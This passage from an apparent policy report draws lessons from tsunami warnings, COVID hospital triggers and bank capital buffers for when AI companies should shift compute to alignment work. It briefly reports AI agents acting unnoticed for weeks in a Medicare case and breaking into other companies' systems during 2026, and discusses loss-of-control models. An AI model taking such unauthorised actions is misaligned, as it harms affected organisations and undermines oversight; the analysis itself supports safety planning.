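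*Tsunami and Earthquake Warning Systems*, a World Bank note by Ishiwatari, cites government interviews in which almost half of the people in the affected areas had received no tsunami information or evacuation order. Between 60 and 70 percent had not received the revised, higher forecasts, because the power and phone networks had failed or they were already on the move. Ishiwatari and the agency both think the low initial forecast probably delayed evacuation. Some people seem to have concluded that a three-metre wave would not get over the seawall, and the report of a 0.2-metre wave may have reassured them further.

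Even so, about 582,000 of the 602,000 people in the flooded areas escaped, or 97 percent, according to GFDRR's *Knowledge Note 2-6*, from the same World Bank series. *Tsunami Evacuation*, by Leonard, Matsuo and Murakami, gives 96 percent and credits school programs, hazard maps and evacuation plans that communities had helped to draw up. None of these measures required an accurate forecast of the wave's height, and neither did the evacuation of Katsurashima, where volunteer firefighters went door to door and got everyone to higher ground, including 30 disabled people.

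### Act on a rough signal, then revise it

After the 2011 tsunami, the Japan Meteorological Agency kept its three-minute target for the first warning rather than wait for better data, but changed how it handles unreliable early data. Since 2013, if an earthquake might be of magnitude 8 or more, the first warning assumes the largest earthquake expected in that area. It describes the wave as "Huge" or "High", and figures in metres follow after about 15 minutes. The agency starts with the high estimate because a correction may never reach people whose power has failed.

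The agency also installed 80 seismometers that don't go off scale in strong shaking, and it now checks its quick magnitude estimate against other methods. Applied to the 2011 data, one of these methods gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds, early enough for the first warning. The agency also no longer publishes the heights of small early waves while it still expects a dangerous one.

In November 2016, an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 hit the same area. The South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake* quotes an official as saying they now basically just tell people to stay away from the sea and head for the highest ground. The earthquake was a weak test of the redesigned warnings because the quick method had always worked reasonably well below magnitude 8.

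AI companies have a similar problem when a model becomes too capable for their test tasks to measure precisely. Suppose its time horizon could be anywhere from 16 to 60 hours, and the company has committed to act at 57 hours. Under the Japanese rule, the company would assume 60 until it had a better test. It would start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as building research tasks, and decide about the harder ones after the better test gave a result.

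The unused pressure gauges suggest that a company also needs a rule for who must act on warning data. Without one, it may lose weeks even if it already has data that would give it an earlier warning, such as the transcripts of its own AI agents.

### Where no warning can be fast enough

In 1993, a tsunami hit Hokkaido before the Japan Meteorological Agency had issued any warning. This can happen near the source of an earthquake however good the warning system is. Japanese authorities therefore teach people to leave the coast when they feel an earthquake, without waiting for a warning. The agency has given schools throughout the country two videos about this. People who follow the rule save the time it takes to analyze the data, decide on a warning and spread it. They will also evacuate many times unnecessarily, but walking uphill is a small inconvenience.

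Machines can also act on early signs of danger. Nineteen bullet trains were running on the Tohoku line when the earthquake began, two of them at close to 270 kilometres an hour. A detection system picked up the faint early seismic waves and cut the electricity, and every train stopped safely. Over the years, the railway companies had reduced the time between detection and warning from three seconds to one or two.

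Cutting the power to a train requires no judgment, and the operator can soon restore it. An AI company could automate a pause in a training run in much the same way. A shift to alignment research is harder to automate because people have to choose problems and interpret results. But if management agreed on the first steps in advance, staff could begin them as soon as the trigger fired. This would remove the four weeks allowed for a decision from the 22-week schedule, so it would end in week 18.

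For an AI company, the equivalent of the ground shaking before a tsunami is less clear. The best candidate is probably the visible speed-up in a company's own research that Cotra described, but she thought that signal would come very late.

### What a delay costs in an epidemic

A tsunami does not get bigger because the warning was late. An epidemic does. While cases grow at a steady rate,

cases when the response starts = cases at the beginning × 2^(delay / doubling time)

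Suppose 100 people are infected, cases double every five days, and the response takes 15 days to begin. By the time the response begins, cases will have doubled three times, an eightfold increase to 800. Later days of delay add more cases than earlier ones, with 100 added in the first five days and 400 in the last five. If cases double every three days, the same delay multiplies them by 32.

An outbreak may also grow too large for the planned response. Suppose a health department can trace the contacts of 400 patients. If it is ready on day 10, it can cover every case. If it is not ready until day 15, it can cover only half of them, and the rest continue to spread the disease.

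Resolve to Save Lives' *7-1-7* (2021) proposed a target for such delays, under which authorities should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, report it to public health officials within one day, and respond effectively within seven more. If authorities only just meet this target, they take 15 days, and the outbreak in the example above will have grown eightfold.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, spell out what each number means. For a disease that is not normally present, the clock starts when the first known patient develops symptoms, even if nobody notices at the time. Detection is the date on which any source first records the event. The response is complete only when health workers have carried out seven early actions, as far as they apply:

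- start an investigation
- assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- treat patients and control infection in health facilities
- begin countermeasures in the community
- inform the public
- set up coordination

Three later studies looked at countries that had adopted the target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covers Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026) covers Cambodia, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers Thailand.

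| Study | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response complete in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia, 2024–25 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Mom and colleagues, Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

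The later results look better, but they don't prove that the target made anyone faster, because the events were selected differently. In the first study, officials picked events that represented their country's risks and for which they had data, while the later studies were meant to include every recorded event. The percentages also measure only the speed of a response, not its quality.

In the five countries, health workers began at least one of the seven actions within a day of notification in 80 percent of events, but the median time to complete all seven was eight days. An AI company that announces a shift on the day of the signal may likewise be far from a usable result. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and the most common obstacle to the response was a lack of money or supplies that officials could release quickly.

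The Thai figures also show how a process with several fairly reliable steps can often fail as a whole. Each target was met in 73 to 85 percent of events, but all three were met in only half. This is close to the 52 percent expected if the steps were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83). By the same arithmetic, a company whose six steps each had an 85 percent chance of finishing on schedule would finish all six on schedule only 38 percent of the time. The company could finish the whole project on time more often if steps that ended early made up for late ones.

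AI companies could record the same dates for their own incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn what its agents had done, against a target of seven days. It then took at least ten more days to tell the government, against a target of one.

### Hospital admissions as a trigger in Austin

Austin, Texas, is a rare case of a city using a trigger that researchers had calculated. In 2020 its leaders wanted to keep COVID-19 from overwhelming the hospitals while closing businesses for as short a time as possible, so they needed to know what to measure and at what level to act.

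In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) used daily COVID hospital admissions, averaged over a week, to decide when to impose restrictions. Admissions were more reliable than confirmed cases, which rose and fell with the number of tests, and faster than deaths, which came weeks after infection. But admissions also lag infections, so many of the people who will need a bed next week are already infected when a city imposes restrictions.

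A trigger therefore has to allow for growth that has already happened but is not yet visible. Suppose admissions double every 10 days and restrictions take 12 days to affect them (invented figures). Admissions will reach 2.3 times the trigger level before they stop rising. If the hospitals can cope with 100 new patients a day, the city has to act when admissions reach about 43 a day. An AI trigger is set below the danger level by the same calculation.

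Duque and colleagues simulated the epidemic under different triggers, rather than solving a formula like this one, and looked for the trigger that required the fewest days of lockdown while keeping hospitals within capacity. The best was 80 hospital admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, with an expected 135 days of lockdown. A trigger of 50 should also have protected the hospitals, but it would have required more than 150 additional days of lockdown. When the trigger was too high, the simulated hospitals overflowed.

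In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) extended the model to four stages of restrictions. They gave each day in a stage ten times the penalty of a day in the next milder one, and searched for the thresholds with the lowest expected total penalty. The thresholds had to keep intensive care within its 331 beds in at least 95 percent of simulations. They then tested the chosen thresholds on 300 new simulations and compared them with other rules.

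| Rule | Strictest stage begins at | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Median days in strictest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Optimized, two stages | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive-care beds filled by COVID patients | 38% | 39 |
| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

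The French rule had a much higher risk of overflow than the optimized four-stage rule and also needed more days of the strictest measures. This is probably because intensive-care beds fill up later than admissions rise, so the restrictions start late and have to last longer. Between the two optimized rules, putting milder stages first cut the median time under the strictest stage from 65 days to 14. For alignment work, this supports raising the safety share in steps rather than in one large shift, though only by analogy. The comparison is biased toward the optimized rules because Yang and colleagues tuned them to the same model they used for the test.

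In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and lowered the thresholds for the two strictest stages. City officials feared that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they waited to announce the new thresholds until admissions began to rise. Austin entered the strictest stage on December 23 and stayed in it for 48 days. The number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on January 12.

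By March 22, 2021, the county that includes Austin had reported 73 COVID deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues credit the alert system with part of this difference. That is plausible, but the county differs from the rest of Texas in other ways, and nobody knows how Austin would have done without the system. The near miss in January is more informative, because if the city had kept thresholds designed for 331 beds, it would probably have acted too late to stay within 200.

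*The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* describes a Canadian study in which virus levels in wastewater led hospital admissions by 10 to 14 days. After mass vaccination, the lead was only three or four days. An AI company that relies on an early indicator should likewise keep checking how much warning the indicator gives, because the lead time may shrink.

### What carries over to alignment work

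The tsunami rules apply best where a company's measurements are rough and its first steps take few resources. Austin's method is harder to apply. A company could simulate its own response under different triggers, and it should recalculate when its circumstances change, for example when it loses reviewers. But Yang and colleagues fit their model to months of local hospital data, and they knew how many beds there were. An AI company has neither comparable data nor a known danger level.

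People also agree on how dangerous a tsunami is. Residents of Miyagi knew that ten metres of water is deadly, and a tsunami's speed can be calculated from the depth of the sea. An AI company's managers could have a perfect measurement of a model's time horizon and still disagree about whether the result was dangerous. Japan also had the chance to improve its warning system after the tsunamis of 1993 and 2011, whereas a company whose first serious warning comes too late may not get another chance.

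The other large difference is that developers influence how fast the danger approaches, which tsunami forecasters can't do. A city can slow an epidemic, and Austin's triggers depended on this. The model behind them assumed that the strictest stage cut transmission by 78 percent. A company that takes compute for alignment only from what serves its customers resembles a city that adds hospital beds but imposes no restrictions, so that it can treat more patients while cases keep doubling.

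This influence can make matters worse, because a company earns money from the same progress that brings the danger closer, and a rival may speed up while the company hesitates. But a company can also use it to delay the danger, which no coastal town can do. If its alignment work is running late, it can stop training stronger models until the work catches up, which gains time as long as its rivals don't reach the danger point first.

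## What do banking-crisis warnings show about the price of acting early?

A false tsunami warning makes people walk uphill unnecessarily. A false warning of a banking crisis does more harm, because regulators' precautions can make lending more expensive for years. But regulators have records of dozens of past crises, so they can measure how early a warning sign appeared and how often it was wrong.

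### A precaution that takes a year

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital relative to risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, added the countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators raise this extra requirement when credit grows too fast and lower it when banks come under stress, so that banks can take losses without cutting lending.

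The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets a normal range for the buffer of 0 to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. At the maximum, a bank with €100 billion of these assets needs €2.5 billion of extra capital. Regulators announce an increase up to 12 months in advance to give banks time to meet it, while a cut takes effect immediately.

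Coudert and Idier (2017) argue that regulators need a forecast at least one to three years ahead, because raising the buffer just before a crisis would make matters worse for banks.

The full delay is longer than the notice period because economic data arrive late. Netpress' *Countercyclical capital buffer rate to remain at 2 percent in Q2 2027* (2026) reports that North Macedonia's central bank relied mainly on data for the last quarter of 2025 to set the buffer for the second quarter of 2027, six quarters later.

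### The credit-to-GDP gap

The Basel guidance recommends a common starting point for the decision, the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = credit / GDP − long-term trend of that ratio

Credit here means everything that households and non-financial companies owe, whoever lent it. The trend moves slowly and uses only data available at the time. If credit is 130 percent of GDP and the trend is 124 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 and reaches its maximum at 10. In between,

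buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

so a gap of 6 gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. The Committee wanted a lower threshold that the gap would cross at least two to three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. Its figures for the United Kingdom, where it dates the crisis to the third quarter of 2007, show how the formula would have worked.

| Quarter | Quarters before the crisis | Gap | Suggested buffer |
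|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q3 | 12 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q3 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006 Q1 | 6 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q2 | 5 | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| 2006 Q3 | 4 | 10.0 | 2.5% |

If British regulators had received each quarter's data immediately and given 12 months' notice, the full buffer would have come into force in the quarter when the crisis began. With North Macedonia's six-quarter delay, banks would have had about half of it.

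The Basel Committee also lists the gap before 24 crises. In the third year before the crisis, the average gap was above 2 points in all nine of the most severe cases and in seven of the nine other domestic crises. It was above 2 points in only two of the six crises that reached banks through their exposures abroad. Germany's ratio was 11 points below its trend in the year before its 2007 crisis, so the formula would have suggested no buffer.

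This record makes the indicator look somewhat better than it is, because the Committee chose its thresholds by looking at many of the same crises. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* describes the same weakness in older research, where economists often fitted models to known crises, and the models then failed on new data.

### What regulators need from a warning

Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In a 2012 draft of *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, they argued that a signal should arrive at least one and a half to two years before a crisis. Banks need up to a year to comply, the data arrive late, and policymakers usually watch a trend for some time before acting.

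They also thought a signal could come too early, and set the limit at about five years before a crisis. Booms are popular, and a regulator who restrains a boom years before anything goes wrong faces political pressure and claims that this time is different. A signal should also be stable, because policymakers find it hard to act on one that keeps switching on and off.

In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann also require that indicators be easy to interpret, since policymakers are likely to ignore a signal that makes no intuitive sense to them. They tested several indicators on past crises, using a method that doesn't require choosing a threshold beforehand.

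Suppose a regulator sounds an alarm whenever the gap is above 9. Researchers can calculate the share of crises the alarm would have caught and the share of calm periods in which it would have sounded. They repeat this for every possible threshold and plot the first share against the second to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

A useless indicator gives a diagonal line, because if it catches 30 percent of crises, it also gives false alarms in 30 percent of calm periods. A perfect indicator's curve reaches the top left corner, where every crisis is caught with no false alarms. The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen period before a crisis than in a randomly chosen calm period. It is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one.

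| Indicator | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | 1 quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt service ratio | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Property price gap | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. It is the best predictor just before a crisis, when banks no longer have time to raise capital. The credit gap does better two or three years ahead, although the differences between the two are too small to be statistically certain. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013) reports the same pattern in its final version. Property prices often slow or fall before a crisis, so a regulator who waited for confirmation would see that warning disappear.

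An AI company should therefore judge a possible trigger by how well it works at the lead time the company needs. By that standard, the visible speed-up in research that Cotra described would be a poor trigger.

With a threshold of 9, the credit gap caught 80 percent of 30 crises and gave false alarms in about 21 percent of calm periods. Calm periods are much more common than crises, so when an indicator crossed its threshold, a crisis followed within three years only about half the time. Some of the false alarms were early warnings, since the gap tends to rise five to seven years before a crisis.

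A lower threshold gives more warning. In the British figures, a threshold of 9 would have given five quarters' warning of the crisis, and a threshold of 4 would have given eight. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, a threshold of 4 also catches at least 90 percent of crises, but with more false alarms. *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* presents a model that would have warned of the crisis in the United States in the second quarter of 2006, also five quarters ahead. Five quarters is very little time, because 12 months' notice would have left only one.

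### Which threshold costs least?

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to act unnecessarily. Imagine 1,000 periods, 100 of which come before a crisis. Acting costs 1 unit each time, whether or not a crisis follows. A crisis that catches banks unprepared costs M units more than one they have prepared for. The total loss is then

loss = number of times the regulator acts + M × number of missed crises

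In the table below, the catch and false-alarm rates at a threshold of 9 are close to the measured ones, and the other figures are invented.

| Rule | Crises caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Loss if M = 10 | Loss if M = 50 | Loss if M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| Act above 3 | 95 | 450 | 595 | **795** | 1,045 |
| Act above 6 | 90 | 315 | 505 | 905 | 1,405 |
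| Act above 9 | 80 | 180 | **460** | 1,260 | 2,260 |
| Act above 12 | 50 | 72 | 622 | 2,622 | 5,122 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Dividing the total loss by 1,000 gives the expected loss per period. If a missed crisis causes a loss of 10 units, the regulator should act when the indicator is above 9. If the loss is 50, the best threshold falls to 3. If it is 100, the regulator does best to act in every period, because five of the 455 periods with the indicator below 3 still come before a crisis. Acting in all 455 causes a loss of 455 units but prevents a loss of 500.

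Drehmann and Juselius derive the general rule. If p is the share of periods that come before a crisis and c is the cost of acting, then at the best threshold

slope of the ROC curve = (1 − p) / p × c / (M − c)

With p at 10 percent, c at 1 and M at 10, the slope is 1, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms comes with more than one extra percentage point of crises caught. Lowering it from 12 to 9 is worthwhile because it catches 30 percentage points more crises and adds 12 points of false alarms. Lowering it further to 6 is not, because it catches only 10 points more crises and adds 15 points of false alarms. Drehmann and Juselius note that acting in every period amounts to a permanent minimum standard.

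Losing control of advanced AI would presumably do far more than 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary shift of compute, which favors doing some alignment work all the time. But the calculation doesn't show how much work to do, because a large enough M justifies devoting almost any share of compute to it, including shares no company would accept. The calculation also assumes that acting early works as well as acting late, which supporters of waiting for better AI workers would deny.

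Regulators don't know these costs precisely either. Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation in which realistic assumptions could justify caring almost exclusively about either missed crises or false alarms.

### Fewer false alarms mean slower detection

Another way to avoid false alarms is to wait for more evidence before acting. Statisticians have worked out how much delay this adds. Suppose an AI company measures the speed of its own research every week. The readings are noisy, and at some point the true speed jumps to a higher level.

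A standard method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running score. A reading raises the score if it is more likely after a jump than before one, and lowers it if it is less likely. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a set height. A greater height means fewer false alarms, but the score takes longer to climb there after a real jump. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden showed that, when false alarms are rare, even the best method has a worst-case delay of about

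detection delay = ln(T) / D

T is the average number of readings between false alarms, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is the average evidence that one reading adds after the jump. If the noise follows a bell curve and the jump is s standard deviations, D is s² / 2.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay for a jump of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (52 readings) | 7.9 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
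| 10 years (520 readings) | 12.5 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

The 22-week schedule allowed two weeks for detection. With the smaller jump, it would end in about week 28 if the company accepted one false alarm a year, and about week 32 or 33 if it accepted one in ten years. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds four or five weeks. Halving the noise has a larger effect, cutting the detection delay by three quarters.

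Real delays would probably be longer, because the formula assumes that errors in different weeks are independent and that the company knows what readings to expect before and after the jump. If every weekly test has the same flaw, more weeks of testing add little evidence.

### A buffer in normal times

Regulators have not followed the credit gap closely, which limits how much a good indicator can help. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities based their buffers neither on the Basel guide nor on the variables recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system.

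Many regulators now require banks to hold a capital buffer even when they consider the risks normal, an approach called a positive neutral rate. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 countries and territories that have adopted it or are doing so. The rates range from 0.5 percent in Greece to 2 percent in the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland. ESRB (2025) also counts 17, but only within the European Economic Area. By November 2025, early activation of the buffer was increasingly common in the euro area and beyond, according to Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues (2025) in *Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data*.

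One reason for the change is that regulators may recognize a risk too late or underestimate it, and so fail to build the buffer in time. Another is that some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England released its buffer after the EU membership referendum and again during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could not have foreseen either event in time to build a buffer specifically for it.

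The Bank of England also estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Today's standing buffer of 2 percent would have covered roughly half of that, though it is still more than the 1.3 percent that a buffer based on the credit gap would have reached after a six-quarter delay.

The standing buffer is costly because banks must hold the capital every year, including the many years without a crisis. The Basel Committee reports that in some places the neutral rate increases the total buffer when risks are high, but the ESRB says that the European authorities using it do not expect higher requirements at the peak. If those authorities are right, banks must build up the capital earlier but will not need a larger total. The change also weakens the link between the buffer and its original purpose. In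 2023, Hong Kong amended its law so that regulators could require a buffer without first finding excessive credit growth.

Permanent precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026) records complaints at a financial-industry seminar that some buffers and floors had no clear justification, and that banks could not tell what capital rules they would face in another country. A regulator replied that risks in commercial property remained in some places. The complaints were about the wider set of capital rules, but they apply to any buffer without a stated condition for removing it.

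*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the credit gap but defends it as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Regulators can keep a standing buffer and raise it further when the gap widens.

### What this suggests for a safety share

A minimum safety share, which some people have already proposed for AI companies, would be similar to a standing buffer for banks. The argument for both is that having too much is quicker to correct than having too little. Banks need up to a year to build the buffer, but regulators can release it in a day. An AI company needs months to build tasks and train reviewers, but it can return chips to customers within days.

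However, the evidence behind the two is very different. The Netherlands based its 2 percent partly on its banks' actual losses between 2007 and 2016, which peaked at €12 billion. AI developers have no record of past losses of control, so they can't draw an ROC curve for a trigger or estimate how often a threshold would miss. Even with 30 crises, Aldasoro and colleagues advise caution. They compared all their main indicators on the same 19 crises, 12 of which belonged to the global financial crisis of 2007–09.

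Developers could test triggers on milder events, for example by checking whether a benchmark rose before AI sped up their own research or before their agents broke into other companies' systems. That would show whether the benchmark gives early warning of those events, but not whether it gives early warning of a loss of control.

Bank capital is also more flexible than alignment research. A euro of capital absorbs a euro of losses, whether the cause is a property crash or a pandemic. An alignment method developed for today's models may not work on a later model that turns out to be dangerous, so a company could devote a large share of its resources to safety for years and still lack the result it needs.

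Banks also have some protection from competitors that skip the precaution. When a country raises its buffer, foreign banks must hold the same extra capital, up to 2.5 percent, against their loans there. An AI company that raises its safety share on its own has no such protection.

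## Does fast capability growth make a single threshold late?

A company without protection from competitors has a commercial reason to keep its safety share low until AI crosses some threshold. The lead-time formula gives that threshold on the assumption that every doubling of capability takes the same time. If AI speeds up AI research, later doublings take less time, and the company loses most of its warning just when it planned to respond.

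### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose the danger point is six doublings away. A company sets its trigger two doublings below that point, at a quarter of the danger level. Capability has been doubling every four months, so the company expects eight months of warning. But from now on each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before (an invented figure), so the six doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3 months. The trigger fires after almost 12 months, and capability reaches the danger point about three months later. By then, a company carrying out a 22-week response has built the research tasks but barely begun the research.

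If d is the length of the first doubling, r the ratio of each doubling to the last, n the number of doublings to the danger point and k the number between the trigger and the danger point, then

warning time = d × r^(n − k) × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

The table uses the same six doublings, with the first taking four months.

| Each doubling takes | Warning from a trigger at 25% of the danger level | Trigger level needed for six months of warning |
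|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 8.0 months | 35% |
| 90% as long | 5.0 months | 19% |
| 80% as long | 2.9 months | 9% |
| 70% as long | 1.6 months | 5% |

No real trend can follow this formula forever, because at 80 percent it would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months. A chip shortage or the time experiments take would eventually slow the trend. But the example only needs the pattern to last for six doublings.

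Gan's (2026) model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has the same shape. Over an 18-month takeoff, compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. By the end, research goes ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute. AI takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway up the model's capability scale. Gan's formulas also give how long each quarter of the scale takes and its share of the total hazard, which is the accumulated risk of irreversibly losing control of AI.

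| Part of the capability scale | Time it takes | Share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 months | 9% |
| Second quarter | 4.1 months | 16% |
| Third quarter | 1.9 months | 27% |
| Last quarter | 1.0 month | 48% |

A trigger halfway up the scale would give three months of warning. It would have to be about a third of the way up to allow a 22-week response before the end of the period, and about a fifth of the way up to allow a lead time of 8.2 months. Gan assumed both the tenfold speed-up and the concentration of hazard late in the period, so the table illustrates the problem but is not evidence that it will happen.

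### One model can pass both levels

Capability also rises in steps, because companies train separate models. Say it doubles every four months on average, and the trigger again sits two doublings below the danger point. If a new model arrives every four months and is one doubling better than the last, the first model above the trigger always arrives eight months before the first one above the danger point. If a new model arrives once a year and is three doublings better, the company gets twelve months of warning two times out of three. One time in three, the new model passes both levels at once and there is no warning. The average warning is still eight months, but the company can't plan on getting it.

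Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that the company's models are safe, but it lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies with scale as one limitation of that argument.

A company can break a large jump in capability into smaller steps by testing a model several times during training. It can also set its tests to trigger some distance below the level it is worried about, as Anthropic's first policy did. If a finished model is above the danger point, the company can decide not to use it, but this does not fully protect against harm because several of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were training or testing their models.

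### When nobody can say whether the threshold was crossed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, originally required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a stated capability level. Explaining why it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said these levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

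Biological weapons are its main example. Claude models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests alone didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a trial takes eight months and capability doubles every four months, the newest models are two doublings above the ones it tested, which is the whole distance from the trigger to the danger point in the first example.

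Anthropic still took what it calls a precautionary approach and, without waiting for certainty, applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025. The company says the ambiguity mostly weakened its case for getting other companies and governments to act. It also attributed the rewrite to a political climate hostile to regulation and to requirements at higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone.

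The ASL-3 safeguards were affordable, which probably made it easier to act on unclear evidence. An expensive response discourages acting on such evidence. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could require very costly measures or even a pause. Suddenly moving a quarter of a company's compute would also be expensive, and managers who want to avoid it can ask for one more test. With a four-month doubling time, a month of further testing uses up a quarter of a doubling.

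The rewrite also removed Anthropic's implied commitment to stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. That commitment could have made up for a late trigger, because a company that actually stops can respond late and still finish before the danger point, at least in its own models. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions. They are still concerned about the loss of the commitment, although their overall view of the new policy became more positive as they studied it.

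Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for automated AI research. The old policy's next threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A threshold like that is crossed only after progress has sped up, when the remaining doublings are already shorter. In the first example, the fourth doubling is the first to take about half the original four months, and when it ends, the danger is three months away.

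Anthropic had revised this threshold again by August. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions between February and July 8. Frequent revision can be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it makes the policy a weaker promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could rewrite a gradual schedule just as easily.

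The policy can still trigger action. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by November 19, 2026.

### Lower thresholds, several thresholds and forecasts

A single threshold can still give timely warning when capabilities grow fast, if it is set low enough. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, a trigger at 9 percent of the danger level gives the same six months of warning as a trigger at 35 percent under steady growth, but it causes more false alarms.

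A company could also base its trigger on a forecast instead of a fixed level. For example, it could update its forecast after each doubling and act as soon as it expects the danger within eight months. If it assumes that all remaining doublings will be as long as the latest one, it acts after the third doubling, with five months left, which is a few days too short for a 22-week response. If it also expects doublings to keep shortening, it acts after the second doubling, with 7.6 months left. Both rules leave much more time than the fixed trigger, which left three months.

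The acceleration is hard to detect in time. After the second doubling, in month seven, capability is only 15 percent higher than it would have been under steady growth. Measurement error could easily hide a gap that small. The gap doesn't reach a factor of two until almost month twelve, when the fixed trigger fires anyway. A company that waits for proof of acceleration before lowering its trigger therefore gains nothing from the forecast. It has to allow for some acceleration before any appears in its own data.

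Several thresholds would lower the stakes of each decision. The first might only require the company to build tasks, and a later one would require it to move most of the compute. Managers would have less reason to dispute any single crossing, and a false alarm at the first threshold would waste a few weeks of a small team's time.

A schedule that raises the safety share continuously still depends on measurements, which can be out of date. If the share rises by five percentage points with every doubling and the company's data are three months old, the share is almost four points too low when doublings take four months, and ten points too low when they take six weeks. But under this schedule some work is already running, and going from 20 to 30 percent is quicker than going from almost nothing to 30.

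EleutherAI's model gives another reason to prefer gradual change. In the model, uncooperative behavior grows or shrinks depending on how well people and cooperative AI systems detect and correct it, so people don't lose control of AI in a single handover, and no particular level separates safety from danger. EleutherAI treats 10 percent as high risk but calls that figure somewhat arbitrary. Observed misbehavior is a useful warning because it usually rises along with actual misbehavior, but for every path that ends well, the model has one that looks almost the same and ends badly.

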